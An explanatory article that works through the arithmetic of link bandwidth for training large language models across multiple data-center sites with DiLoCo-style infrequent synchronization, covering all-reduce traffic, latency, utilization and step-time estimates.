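# How Much Bandwidth Is Needed to Train Large AI Models Across Several Sites with Infrequent Synchronization

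## What Training Sites Send Each Other

A large language model predicts text one piece at a time, and its abilities depend on its parameters, the numbers that training gradually adjusts. The number of parameters, N, ranges from a few billion in small models to 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3 and more than a trillion in some others. Adjusting that many parameters takes thousands of specialized chips, which companies have mostly kept in one place because the chips constantly exchange data. Since 2023, researchers have been working on a method in which several sites each train a full copy of the model for a while without exchanging data, then merge the copies. The link speed these sites need can mostly be calculated with arithmetic.

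In these calculations, a site is a group of chips that share a fast local network and train one full copy of the model. Research papers call this a worker, a replica or a learner. M is the number of sites.

### One step of ordinary training

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the adjustment to each parameter that would reduce the error. The gradient has one number per parameter, so a model with 671 billion parameters has a gradient of 671 billion numbers, regardless of batch size. An optimizer, the rule that turns the gradient into a change to the parameters, then updates the model, and the next step begins with new text.

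The obvious way to spread training over several sites is data parallelism. Each site holds the same copy of the model and computes a gradient from its share of the batch. The sites then average their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, which leaves every site with the same average. Since every site applies that average to the same parameters, the copies stay identical, and the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if one large site had processed the whole batch.

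Splitting the batch over more sites shortens the computing that each site does per step, but after every step each site must still send a gradient with as many numbers as the model has parameters. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI estimated how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3 over ordinary home connections, which upload at about 60 million bits per second. One exchange, at 32 bits per number and counting both sending and receiving, would take about eight days, and the whole run of roughly 235,000 steps would take about 5,000 years.

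### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed that the sites simply exchange data much less often. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and it now covers a family of methods. The idea descends from federated averaging, an older technique for training a model on many mobile phones while each phone keeps its own data. A round goes like this:

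1. Every site starts from the same parameters.
2. Each site takes H ordinary optimizer steps on its own share of the data, and nothing crosses between sites. These are the inner steps. The 2023 paper settled on H = 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started the round with. The difference is its outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies this average to the parameters from the start of the round. The result is the new shared model.
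6. Every site overwrites its own copy with the shared model, and the next round begins.

In a simple example, two sites use H = 3 to train a model with a single parameter that starts at 10.

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Outer gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 10 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| Site B | 10 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 0.8 |

We subtract the new value from the old one because optimizers subtract gradients, so a positive outer gradient means that the parameter should go down. The average outer gradient here is 1.0. The simplest outer optimizer subtracts all of it from the old value, which gives 9.0, the mean of 8.8 and 9.2. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that plain averaging of the copies is equivalent to using basic gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 as the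 outer optimizer.

DiLoCo normally goes beyond plain averaging by using Nesterov momentum, which adds a running total of earlier outer gradients to the current one. With the 2023 paper's settings (learning rate 0.7, momentum 0.9) and the usual software implementation of the rule, the first round of the toy case moves the parameter by 0.7 × (1.0 + 0.9 × 1.0) = 1.33, to 8.67, which is further than either site moved it alone. Douillard and colleagues also tried plain averaging and got poor results.

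The choice of outer optimizer affects the model but not the traffic between sites, because the optimizer works on numbers the sites have already exchanged. In the toy case, each site sends and receives one number per round. Data-parallel training over the same three steps would have needed three exchanges of that size. In general, DiLoCo cuts traffic by a factor of H, so data-parallel training has the same traffic as DiLoCo with H = 1. The two training procedures aren't generally equivalent at H = 1, however. Douillard and colleagues equate them only when the inner optimizer is basic gradient descent. Their paper describes DiLoCo as sending a message every few minutes and data-parallel training as sending one every few hundred milliseconds.

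AdamW, the optimizer that most developers use for the inner steps, keeps two running averages for every parameter, so a site sharing its full state would send three numbers per parameter instead of one. Douillard and colleagues tested sending all three, found no significant improvement, and let each site keep its own averages from round to round.

Implementations differ in how they average the sites' parameters. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, used an all-reduce among the sites. The 2026 version uses a central synchronizer, which collects parameters from the sites, does the subtraction and sends back the updated model, so that a site with broken hardware doesn't hold up the others. It also sends the model in pieces, spread over the round. With two sites, each sends one model's worth of numbers per round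 under either scheme. With more sites, the amount each sends depends on how the data is routed through the network.

Synchronizing less often saves bandwidth but lets the copies of the model drift apart. By the end of a round, they have trained on different text and their weights differ, so averaging them does not give the same result as training one model on all the text. Only experiments can show how much this reduces quality and how the reduction grows with H and M.

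### Bits, bytes and two kinds of slowness

Storage is measured in bytes and link speed in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, and forgetting that factor is probably the easiest mistake to make in these calculations. Charles and colleagues store each parameter and gradient entry in 16 bits, a common choice. At b bits per parameter, one copy of a model with N parameters takes N × b bits. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so a copy at 16 bits takes 10.7 trillion bits, or 1.34 terabytes. At 32 bits, as in the 5,000-year calculation, it takes twice that.

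The prefixes go up in thousands. A Gbit/s is a billion bits per second, a Tbit/s a thousand times that, and a Pbit/s a thousand times more again. Real links cover the entire range. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over 2–5 Gbit/s, which he describes as a speed that existing internet connections between data centers can more or less provide. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives 200 Tbit/s for MAREA, an undersea cable across the Atlantic. At the top end, Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes capacities of 16–48 Pbit/s between a pair of the company's data center regions. Here is how long one 16-bit copy of a 671-billion-parameter model would take on each, if it had the link to itself:

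| Link | Speed | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 60 Mbit/s | 2 days |
| Google's four-region run, upper end | 5 Gbit/s | 36 minutes |
| One network port on an Nvidia AI server | 400 Gbit/s | 27 seconds |
| The whole MAREA cable | 200 Tbit/s | 54 milliseconds |
| Meta's region pair, lower end | 16 Pbit/s | 0.7 milliseconds |

These times follow from bandwidth, the number of bits a link accepts per second. Latency, the delay before the first bit arrives, depends mainly on distance. Light in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a 4,800-kilometer path adds 24 milliseconds at any bandwidth. The time to send a message is roughly its length divided by the bandwidth, plus the latency. For a DiLoCo round over 5 Gbit/s, that is 36 minutes plus 24 milliseconds, so the latency can be ignored.

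Epoch AI planned a hypothetical data-parallel run of a 72-trillion-parameter model over 23 sites, with 6 Pbit/s links and about 5 seconds of computing per step. Each exchange would take around 190 milliseconds to transfer the data and 24 milliseconds to cover the distance, just within the 250 milliseconds the plan allowed. Latency matters much more for traffic inside a site. Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers split single layers, and even single matrix multiplications, over many chips, which then exchange intermediate results many times within one step. A 24-millisecond delay at each of these exchanges would add up quickly, so it makes sense to keep a full copy of the model within one site and use long-distance links only for merging.

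Bandwidth is also plentiful inside a site. A rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs has 72 ports of 400 Gbit/s, or 28.8 Tbit/s in total, and Epoch AI estimates about 44 Pbit/s for all the racks of a 300-megawatt site together. Links between sites have no typical bandwidth. They range from a few Gbit/s to Meta's tens of Pbit/s, a factor of about ten million, depending on how much capacity someone has paid to install.

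### Why anyone trains across sites

One reason to train across several sites is electricity. Epoch AI cites projections of training clusters that draw 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can produce. Its researchers looked for unused capacity at American gas plants and found at most about 800 megawatts at a single location, so their hypothetical training run needed 23 plants. Requests to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any one facility, and that the company has therefore built a dedicated network between its AI data centers, adding over 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. Microsoft sells computing on that network, which is a reason to discount its argument somewhat. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training*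 (2025), a paper on governance, also predicts that power constraints will push developers toward training across sites.

It is less clear how soon companies will split training runs across sites. Epoch AI thinks they will keep preferring single large campuses while they can get them, because a split run has more points of failure and needs more engineering. So far they can get them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

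The other reason is that the chips are already scattered. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI counted computing power equal to about 15.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit), and the largest site had about 300,000, less than 2 percent. Some of the rest sits idle for long stretches. Douillard talks about turning "stranded resources" into useful capacity, including older chips that run at a different speed from the new ones.

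Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model and a simulated day-and-night cycle. Four sites were always available, and up to twelve more joined for part of the run. For the same total computation, the extra sites cut training time to 62 percent of what the four sites alone would have needed, compared with a theoretical minimum of 50 percent. Data-parallel training with the same extra sites cut it only to 80 percent, partly because its exchanges slow down when the extra sites are far away and have no reserved bandwidth.

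In that experiment, one company owned everything. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) covers the harder case, in which the spare GPUs belong to many institutions, sit behind firewalls and run incompatible software. Epoch AI doubts that projects of this kind will gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade, more because the chips are hard to collect than because of the network links.

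The two motives tend to go with different links. A company that is short of power in one place can afford to lay fiber. Epoch AI puts the cost of its 4,800-kilometer, 6 Pbit/s network at about $410 million, under 1 percent of the $90 billion for the data centers. With such a link, the company can keep data-parallel training and send a full gradient after every step. According to the same article, Google split its Gemini 2.5 run this way between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested the method with a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Anyone who wants to use chips where they already are has to use existing connections, perhaps a few Gbit/s, and the length of a round then determines whether the run is possible.

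In both cases the chips sit idle if the message hasn't arrived when they need the result. Data-parallel training allows about one step to deliver a model-sized message, while DiLoCo allows H steps. How fast must the link be for a model of N parameters at b bits each, trained on M sites that merge every H steps of t seconds?

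## Calculating the Required Link Speed

The required rate, R, is the amount of data a site sends in one round divided by the time the round lasts:

R = f × N × b / (H × t)

N × b is the size of one copy of the model in bits. The traffic factor, f, is the number of copies each site sends per merge, which depends on how the sites route their data. H × t is the number of seconds a site spends computing between merges. The step time, t, depends on the chips, the model and the batch, and the next section shows how to estimate it.

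A model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 gigabytes. If four sites train it and merge their copies with a ring all-reduce, the traffic factor is 1.5, so each site sends 2.4 trillion bits per round. With merges every 100 steps and 3 seconds per step, a round lasts 300 seconds and the required rate is 8 Gbit/s. If the sites merged after every step (H = 1), each would have to send the same 2.4 trillion bits in 3 seconds, which requires 800 Gbit/s.

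These rates assume full overlap, meaning that the link sends data for the whole round while the chips keep computing. At 8 Gbit/s, the transfer takes exactly as long as the round. On a slower link, it takes longer than the round, so the chips eventually sit idle whatever the traffic schedule. R is therefore the lowest speed that can keep the chips fully busy. Sites that stop computing during the merge need a faster link.

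If the link speed W is already fixed, the same formula gives the minimum number of steps per round, H = f × N × b / (W × t). In the example, this minimum is 160 steps at 5 Gbit/s and 800 steps at 1 Gbit/s. Drift between the copies sets the upper limit on H.

N is the total number of parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given piece of text, but the sites still have to merge all the parameters.

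### How many copies each site sends

The most obvious way to average is for every site to send its outer gradient to every other site. Each site then sends M − 1 copies, which means three copies and 16 Gbit/s in the example, and 31 copies with 32 sites. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of model training, uses this scheme as the baseline for better ones.

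In a ring all-reduce, each site sends data only to the next site in the ring. Suppose sites A, B, C and D form a ring, and each splits its outer gradient into four chunks of 50 gigabytes. A sends its first chunk to B. B adds its own values for that chunk and sends the sum to C, C does the same and sends the new sum to D, and D adds its values to get the total. The other three chunks travel at the same time, each starting from a different site. After three stages, each site holds the total for one chunk. These totals then go around the ring for another three stages, until every site has all four.

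Each site sends one chunk, a quarter of the model, in each of the six stages. That makes 6/4 = 1.5 copies. With M sites there are 2(M − 1) stages and each chunk is 1/M of the model, so

f = 2(M − 1)/M

This is 1 for two sites and approaches 2 as the number of sites grows. Each site also receives as much as it sends.

No other routing among equally connected sites reduces this load. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) cites a proof by Patarasuk and Yuan that in any all-reduce, at least one participant must send 2(M − 1)/M copies and at least one must receive that many. Every site can send less only with the help of a machine that isn't a participant.

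With a central server, each site uploads one copy and downloads one copy per round, so f = 1 for each site, however many sites there are. In the example, this lowers each site's required rate from 8 to 5.3 Gbit/s. But the server has to receive four copies and send four per round, which takes 21.3 Gbit/s in each direction. If the server is at one of the four sites, it exchanges copies with only the other three, so that site needs 16 Gbit/s.

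| Sites (M) | Ring: copies sent per site | Every site to every other: copies sent per site | Central server: copies sent per site | Central server: copies sent by the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 32 | 1.94 | 31 | 1 | 32 |

A central server also adds delay if it waits for the whole model before it replies. The sites' downloads then start only after their uploads finish, so a site that has stopped training waits for two copies of the model to transfer, although its link carries only one in each direction. *Near-Optimal Wafer-Scale Reduce* (2024) describes the same bottleneck among the processors of a single wafer-sized chip, where a node that collects all the data before sending it out again needs at least twice the time of one transfer. A server can avoid most of the extra wait by returning each piece of the model as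 soon as it has that piece from every site.

Engineers can also split the server into parts. The synchronizer in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* has one part for each site, and the parts run an all-reduce among themselves. If each part is near its site, the sites exchange all-reduce traffic, so the ring formula applies. The paper's bandwidth simulations use the ring factor. For data-parallel training of a 5-billion-parameter model with 1-second steps, going from two data centers to eight raised the bandwidth needed for 90 percent utilization from 104 to 183 Gbit/s, a ratio of 1.76 compared with 1.75 from the formula.

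In the ring formula, M is the number of sites, not chips, as long as each site acts as a single participant. If the software runs one long ring through all the chips at all the sites, the connection leaving each site carries nearly two copies, even when there are only two sites. Charles and colleagues use the number of chips in the formula when they estimate idealized training times, so their traffic factor is always close to 2, which is twice the minimum for two sites.

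### Sending and receiving

R is the rate each site needs in each direction. If R is 8 Gbit/s, a site sends 8 Gbit/s while receiving 8 Gbit/s. Fiber links between data centers normally carry their rated speed in both directions at once, so a link rated at 8 Gbit/s is enough. Home connections usually upload more slowly than they download, so their upload speed sets the limit.

In the simplest ring of four sites, each site sends everything to one neighbor and receives everything from the other, so every link carries data one way and its return direction is idle. In a two-way ring, the sites split the outer gradient into halves and send one half clockwise and the other counterclockwise. Each site still sends 1.5 copies in total, but only 0.75 to each neighbor. Its total traffic is still 8 Gbit/s out and 8 Gbit/s in, but each of its two links now carries 4 Gbit/s each way, so the links need only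 half the speed.

With two sites there is nothing to gain, because each site's two neighbors are the same site, and the one link between the two sites is already busy in both directions.

### When training stops for the merge

In the original form of DiLoCo, the sites stop computing while they merge, so the link must be faster than R by a margin that depends on how much idle time the operator accepts. The usual measure is compute utilization, u, the share of time spent computing. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025) uses this measure to compare training methods, with 1.0 as the ideal.

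A round now has two parts: H × t seconds of computing, then f × N × b / W seconds of sending. So

u = (H × t) / (H × t + f × N × b / W)

Dividing the top and bottom by H × t, and using the definition of R, gives u = 1 / (1 + R/W), or u = W / (W + R). Solving for W gives the blocking formula:

W = R × u / (1 − u)

For 50 percent utilization, the link must run at R. For 90 percent it needs 9 times R, for 95 percent 19 times, and for 99 percent 99 times. In the example, 95 percent utilization requires 19 × 8 = 152 Gbit/s. Sending the 2.4 trillion bits then takes 15.8 seconds, after 300 seconds of computing.

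| Link speed | Time to send 2.4 trillion bits | Utilization if training stops | Utilization with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 40 minutes | 11% | 12.5% |
| 8 Gbit/s | 5 minutes | 50% | 100% |
| 72 Gbit/s | 33 seconds | 90% | 100% |
| 152 Gbit/s | 16 seconds | 95% | 100% |
| 800 Gbit/s | 3 seconds | 99% | 100% |

Overlap matters most when the link runs at about R. On a much slower link the chips are mostly idle either way, and on a much faster one the merge finishes so quickly that stopping for it wastes little time. Longer rounds can also compensate for not overlapping. With H = 1,900 in the example, R falls to 0.42 Gbit/s, and the chips reach 95 percent utilization with a blocking merge over an 8 Gbit/s link. This is an option only if the model still trains well with rounds that long.

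Published figures fit the formula. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lists a compute utilization of 36 percent for ordinary DiLoCo at 100 Mbit/s and 53 percent at 200 Mbit/s. Doubling the link speed therefore doubles u / (1 − u), from 0.56 to 1.13.

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet. According to Epoch AI, the sites computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 7. Utilization (u) was therefore 84 percent, and u / (1 − u) was 38/7, or 5.4. If the sites had spread the same data over the 38 minutes of computing, they could have used a link about five times slower, which is also Epoch AI's estimate.

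The blocking formula overestimates the required speed for many data-parallel runs, because chips compute the gradient layer by layer and can send one layer's gradient while they work on another. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) simulates this kind of schedule for a 100-billion-parameter model with 4.9-second steps and gets 471.5 Gbit/s for data-parallel training. With two sites and 16 bits per parameter, R is 327 Gbit/s and the blocking formula gives 6,200 Gbit/s at 95 percent, so the simulated figure is much closer to R. Most data-parallel runs probably need a speed between the results of the two formulas, depending on how well the engineers overlap communication with computation.

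### Why latency hardly matters

The formulas so far leave out latency, which a ring all-reduce incurs at every stage because a site can't pass on a sum until the first part of it has arrived. Four sites need six stages. If every link were as long as the 4,800-kilometer path from the previous section, with its 24-millisecond delay, latency would add 0.14 seconds per merge. That is about 0.05 percent of the 300-second transfer at 8 Gbit/s, and about 1 percent of the 16-second merge in the blocking case at 152 Gbit/s.

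Charles and colleagues include a latency term in their formula for idealized training time. Their slowest illustrative network, which they say does not represent any real system, has bandwidth of 10 Gbit/s and latency of 10 milliseconds. Sending the example's 2.4 trillion bits over it would take 240 seconds, 24,000 times the latency.

Latency matters more when sites merge more often or when there are more of them. With H = 1, the same 0.14 seconds of delay is 5 percent of a 3-second step. The number of stages in a ring grows with M, so 32 sites need 62 stages, which add 1.5 seconds of delay. That is still only 0.5 percent of a 300-second round, but it is half of a 3-second step. For such cases, Avesani and colleagues describe the tree all-reduce, in which data flows up through a branching hierarchy of sites to one at the top and then back down. The total traffic is the same as in a ring,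 but 32 sites would need only about 10 stages, and the delay would shrink to 0.24 seconds. However, the sites near the top of the tree carry more than their share of the data, so the ring is usually better for large transfers.

Latency also accounts for most of the merge time when the message is tiny. The smallest model that Charles and colleagues trained has 35 million parameters. At 10 Gbit/s, the transfers needed to merge it across four sites would take 0.08 seconds, less than the 0.14 seconds of accumulated latency.

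Latency can also slow data transfer over a long link. Common internet protocols send a limited amount of data and then wait for confirmation that it has arrived. On a 4,800-kilometer link, the round trip takes 48 milliseconds, so the sender must have 48 megabytes in transit at any time to keep an 8 Gbit/s link full. A connection with a lower limit will run below the link's rated speed, and W in the formulas should be the speed the connection actually reaches. Engineers can fix this by raising the limit or opening many connections in parallel.

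### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to confuse bytes with bits, which changes the result by a factor of eight. In the example, each site sends 300 gigabytes in 300 seconds, or 1 gigabyte per second, which is 8 Gbit/s, not 1 Gbit/s. Sources differ in which unit they use. Avesani and colleagues' formulas use bytes for the size of each number, so a 16-bit value enters as 2, and their results need to be multiplied by eight before they are compared with a link speed.

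Another error is to confuse the average rate with the peak. DiLoCo reduces the total traffic by a factor of H but, as *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* points out, it does not reduce the peak. Suppose the sites in the example stop training during merges and have 800 Gbit/s links. Each site sends at full speed for 3 seconds and then sends nothing for 300 seconds, so its average rate is 7.9 Gbit/s, about a hundredth of its peak. A link sized for the average gives the 50 percent utilization in the table above unless the software can spread the traffic over the round.

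Rates per link, per server and per site are also easy to mix up. The same traffic could be reported as 8 Gbit/s for a site, 4 Gbit/s for each of its two links, or 8 Mbit/s for each of its 1,000 servers. Charles and colleagues define bandwidth as the speed between each pair of computing nodes, so their figures aren't directly comparable with a site's total capacity. Some network operators also add the two directions together, so 8 Gbit/s each way becomes 16 Gbit/s.

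The factor of two for sending and receiving can be counted twice by mistake. Epoch AI included it when calculating that one exchange of DeepSeek-V3's gradient over a home connection would take eight days. This is correct for a large ring, where f is close to 2, but multiplying by f as well would give 16 days. The earlier table of link speeds shows two days for the same model and connection because it counts one copy at 16 bits, while Epoch AI counted two copies at 32 bits.

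Claimed savings also depend on how many bits per parameter the baseline uses. Douillard and colleagues report that their 2025 method exchanges 400 times fewer bits than data-parallel training. The method merges every 100 steps, which accounts for a factor of 100, and sends 4 bits per parameter, which accounts for the remaining factor of 4. That implies a 16-bit baseline, although they compute gradients in 32 bits. Against a 32-bit baseline, the saving would be a factor of 800. Epoch AI's article puts the saving from 8-bit or 4-bit numbers at 2–4 times compared with 32-bit gradients, but those ratios fit a 16-bit baseline. From 32 bits, the saving would be 4–8 times.

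Finally, t should include only computing time. A training log often records the total time per round, including the wait for the merge. For INTELLECT-1, the total is 45 minutes and the computing time is 38, so using the total would make the calculated rate 16 percent too low. The error grows with the wait, and if the chips are idle half the time, the calculated rate is half of what the sites need.

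## Estimating the Time per Training Step

If a run's logs aren't public, we can estimate its step time, t, from either the chips at a site or the length of the run.

### From the hardware

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model makes its predictions with one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which calculates the gradient, costs twice as much. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, call this the standard approximation and report that it fits their measured run times, because doubling the number of parameters doubled the time per step. This gives

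t = 6 × active parameters × tokens per site per step / effective FLOP/s of the site

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in an ordinary dense model is all of them. Effective FLOP/s is the chips' rated maximum multiplied by the share of it they achieve in training. Epoch AI has seen shares between 17 and 55 percent in notable training runs and assumes 30 percent in its own plans. The same chips could therefore take about three times as long per step in one run as in another.

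The previous section's example assumed 3-second steps for a dense model with 100 billion parameters. If each site processes 30 million tokens per step, it must perform 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in those 3 seconds, which requires 6 × 10¹⁸ effective FLOP/s. A rack of 72 GPUs of Nvidia's GB200 generation has a rated maximum of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and achieves 30 percent of that, so each site needs about 56 racks, which draw roughly 11 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta provides 3 × 10²⁰ effective FLOP/s, 50 times as much as each site needs here.

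Dividing the same chips and total batch among more sites doesn't change the time per training step, t, because each site's share of both shrinks by the same factor.

### From the schedule

If the chips are unknown, the run's length and number of updates give the time available for each step:

t = run length / number of updates

The number of updates is the total training tokens divided by the combined batch size of all sites. For DeepSeek-V3, Epoch AI divides 14.8 trillion tokens by 63 million per batch and gets about 235,000 updates. In a hypothetical run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each update would take about 37 seconds. Douillard and colleagues estimated 20.1 seconds per update from DeepSeek's report, which implies about 55 days for the same number of updates. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, they estimated 26.9 seconds.

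The schedule gives an upper limit on t, since the length of a run includes outages and any time the chips spend waiting for other sites. It also gives only an average. The 63 million tokens are DeepSeek-V3's maximum batch, and Epoch AI notes that developers start with smaller batches and increase them during training. Smaller batches on the same chips mean shorter steps, so a link that is fast enough for most of the run could be too slow at the beginning, unless the sites merge less often then.

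The two methods give the same answer when their inputs are consistent. Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run has 4 trillion active parameters, 1.1 billion tokens per update and about 5.5 × 10²¹ effective FLOP/s across all sites, which gives 4.8 seconds per step. Its schedule of 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days requires 1.8 million updates, which also gives 4.8 seconds per step. This agreement doesn't confirm either estimate, because Epoch AI chose the size of the model and its training data to fill the 100 days.

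### Why the number of parameters cancels

The required rate is R = f × N × b / (H × t). In a dense model, the hardware formula makes t proportional to N, so N appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and it cancels:

R = f × b × effective FLOP/s / (6 × H × tokens per site per step)

A larger model has more data to merge, but the site also takes longer over each step, in the same proportion. For example, take two sites with 3 × 10²⁰ effective FLOP/s each, 10 million tokens per site per step, 16 bits per parameter and merges every 100 steps:

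| Parameters | Step time | Length of a round | Data each site sends per merge | Required rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.02 s | 2 s | 1.6 Tbit | 0.8 Tbit/s |
| 1 trillion | 0.2 s | 20 s | 16 Tbit | 0.8 Tbit/s |
| 10 trillion | 2 s | 200 s | 160 Tbit | 0.8 Tbit/s |

The top row is not very realistic. Each site in the table has the computing power of about 200,000 GB200 GPUs, and that many chips would struggle to coordinate a whole training step in 20 milliseconds. A developer would probably train a model of that size on fewer chips or with a larger batch, and either change would lower the required rate.

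With f, b and H fixed, the rate is proportional to a site's computing power per token in its batch. The sites in the table have 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per token, 150 times the 2 × 10¹¹ in the 100-billion-parameter example. That is why that example needed only 8 Gbit/s, even though its four sites gave it a traffic factor of 1.5.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, t depends only on the active parameters, while the sites merge the total. The cancellation is then incomplete, and a ratio remains:

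R = (total parameters / active parameters) × f × b × effective FLOP/s / (6 × H × tokens per site per step)

According to Douillard and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 activates 35 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, a total-to-active ratio of 19. At the two sites in the table, a model with this ratio would need about 15 Tbit/s instead of 0.8. Epoch AI gives 31 billion active parameters and a ratio of 18, but these figures are inconsistent, since 31 billion implies a ratio of 21.6, while a ratio of 18 requires about 37 billion.

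Douillard and colleagues also simulated training DeepSeek-V3 at two or more sites with 20.1-second steps. To keep the chips almost fully busy, their method, Streaming DiLoCo, needed about 4 Gbit/s, and data-parallel training needed 1 Tbit/s. For two sites, the formula gives 1.3 Gbit/s for Streaming DiLoCo (4 bits per parameter, H = 100) and 530 Gbit/s for data-parallel training (16 bits, H = 1). The simulated bandwidths are two to three times higher, which is plausible because neither method spreads its traffic perfectly evenly.

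### A simulation with nearly constant bandwidth

The same paper contains a simulation of dense models with 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. The simulator treats the forward pass, backward pass and data exchange of each layer as separate tasks, and calculates how much of the time the chips spend computing. Douillard and colleagues report that Streaming DiLoCo reaches 95 percent utilization at all three sizes with 1 to 5 Gbit/s, while data-parallel training needs 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s. Their detailed results, also for 95 percent, are somewhat different:

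| Parameters | Assumed step time | Data-parallel | Original DiLoCo | Streaming DiLoCo at 4 bits | R from the formula at 4 bits, two sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.1 s | 222 Gbit/s | 23 Gbit/s | 2.0 Gbit/s | 0.4 Gbit/s |
| 10 billion | 0.8 s | 268 Gbit/s | 34 Gbit/s | 1.4 Gbit/s | 0.5 Gbit/s |
| 100 billion | 4.9 s | 391 Gbit/s | 49 Gbit/s | 1.1 Gbit/s | 0.8 Gbit/s |

The original DiLoCo stops training for each merge, so the blocking formula applies. With two sites and 16 bits per parameter, the formula gives 30, 38 and 62 Gbit/s, 10 to 30 percent above the simulated speeds. In the simulation, some layers probably start transferring before the last step of the round finishes.

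Three assumptions produce most of the savings: the sites merge only every 100 steps, they send 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, and the chips keep computing during transfers. At 16 bits per parameter, the version that keeps computing during transfers needs between 5 and 9 Gbit/s.

The required speed hardly changes with model size because the step time rises 49-fold while the number of parameters rises 100-fold, so the computing power per token in the batch only doubles. The paper doesn't give the number of chips these times are based on. It puts the share of their rated maximum that the chips achieve at 40 percent in the main text but 60 percent in the appendix. On the same chips, steps would take 1.5 times as long at 40 percent as at 60 percent, and the required speed would be a third lower. The simulator also ignores the network inside each site.

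Douillard and colleagues argue that larger models can need less bandwidth because computation grows faster than communication. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about n³ operations, but each matrix holds only n² numbers. However, this advantage applies to merging copies of a model only if the batch grows with the model. With a fixed batch, the computation per step and the data per merge both grow in proportion to N. In the table, R doubles from the smallest model to the largest, yet the simulated speed falls from 2.0 to 1.1 Gbit/s.

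The fall probably comes from how Streaming DiLoCo divides its traffic. It sends three layers at a time, and each piece has a step or two to arrive. Three layers are an eighth of the smallest model but a thirty-sixth of the largest, so the largest model's traffic is spread more evenly over the round and the link can run closer to R.

A few Gbit/s are not enough for every run. If each site processes 10 million tokens per step, training a 100-billion-parameter model with 4.9-second steps takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ effective FLOP/s per site, or 11 of the Nvidia racks described above. A site like Fairwater has about 250 times that computing power. With the same batch, it would finish each step faster and need 0.2 Tbit/s even at 4 bits per parameter.

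### How batch size limits the step time

Larger batches make each step longer and therefore lower the required rate. But there is a limit to how much they help. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the best direction for adjusting the parameters, and beyond some point extra precision is worth little. Researchers call that point the critical batch size. Bergsma and colleagues use this formula for the number of tokens a run needs to reach a given quality:

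tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

Training takes 1.5 times the minimum number of tokens with a batch at half the critical size, twice the minimum at the critical size, and three times the minimum at double the critical size. A developer who uses a larger batch to make do with a slower link therefore needs more chip time to process the extra tokens.

After training about 400 models, Bergsma and colleagues estimated the critical batch size as 0.0471 × D^0.462 sequences of 2,048 tokens, where D is the minimum number of tokens. The formula doesn't include model size. Epoch AI uses it to get a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens for its 2,000-trillion-token run, which gives the 4.8-second step. However, Epoch AI used the run's full token count as D, and a run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum. With half that count as D, the critical batch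 is about 820 million tokens and the step time is 3.5 seconds.

For a fixed run length, the time per step must shrink as the training data grows, because the critical batch size grows more slowly than the data. With ten times as many tokens, the critical batch size grows only 2.9 times, so the run needs about 3.5 times as many updates and each must finish in less than a third of the time. For DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of 117 million tokens if D is the full token count, or 85 million if D is half of it. DeepSeek used a batch of 63 million tokens, which is below both values.

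Some evidence from outside the original experiments supports the formula. Another group trained with different data, shorter sequences and a different learning-rate schedule, and found an exponent of 0.47. Bergsma and colleagues also applied their formula to BERT, an older language model, and predicted a critical batch of about 12 million tokens. Earlier researchers had found that BERT training stopped getting faster when they raised the batch from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens.

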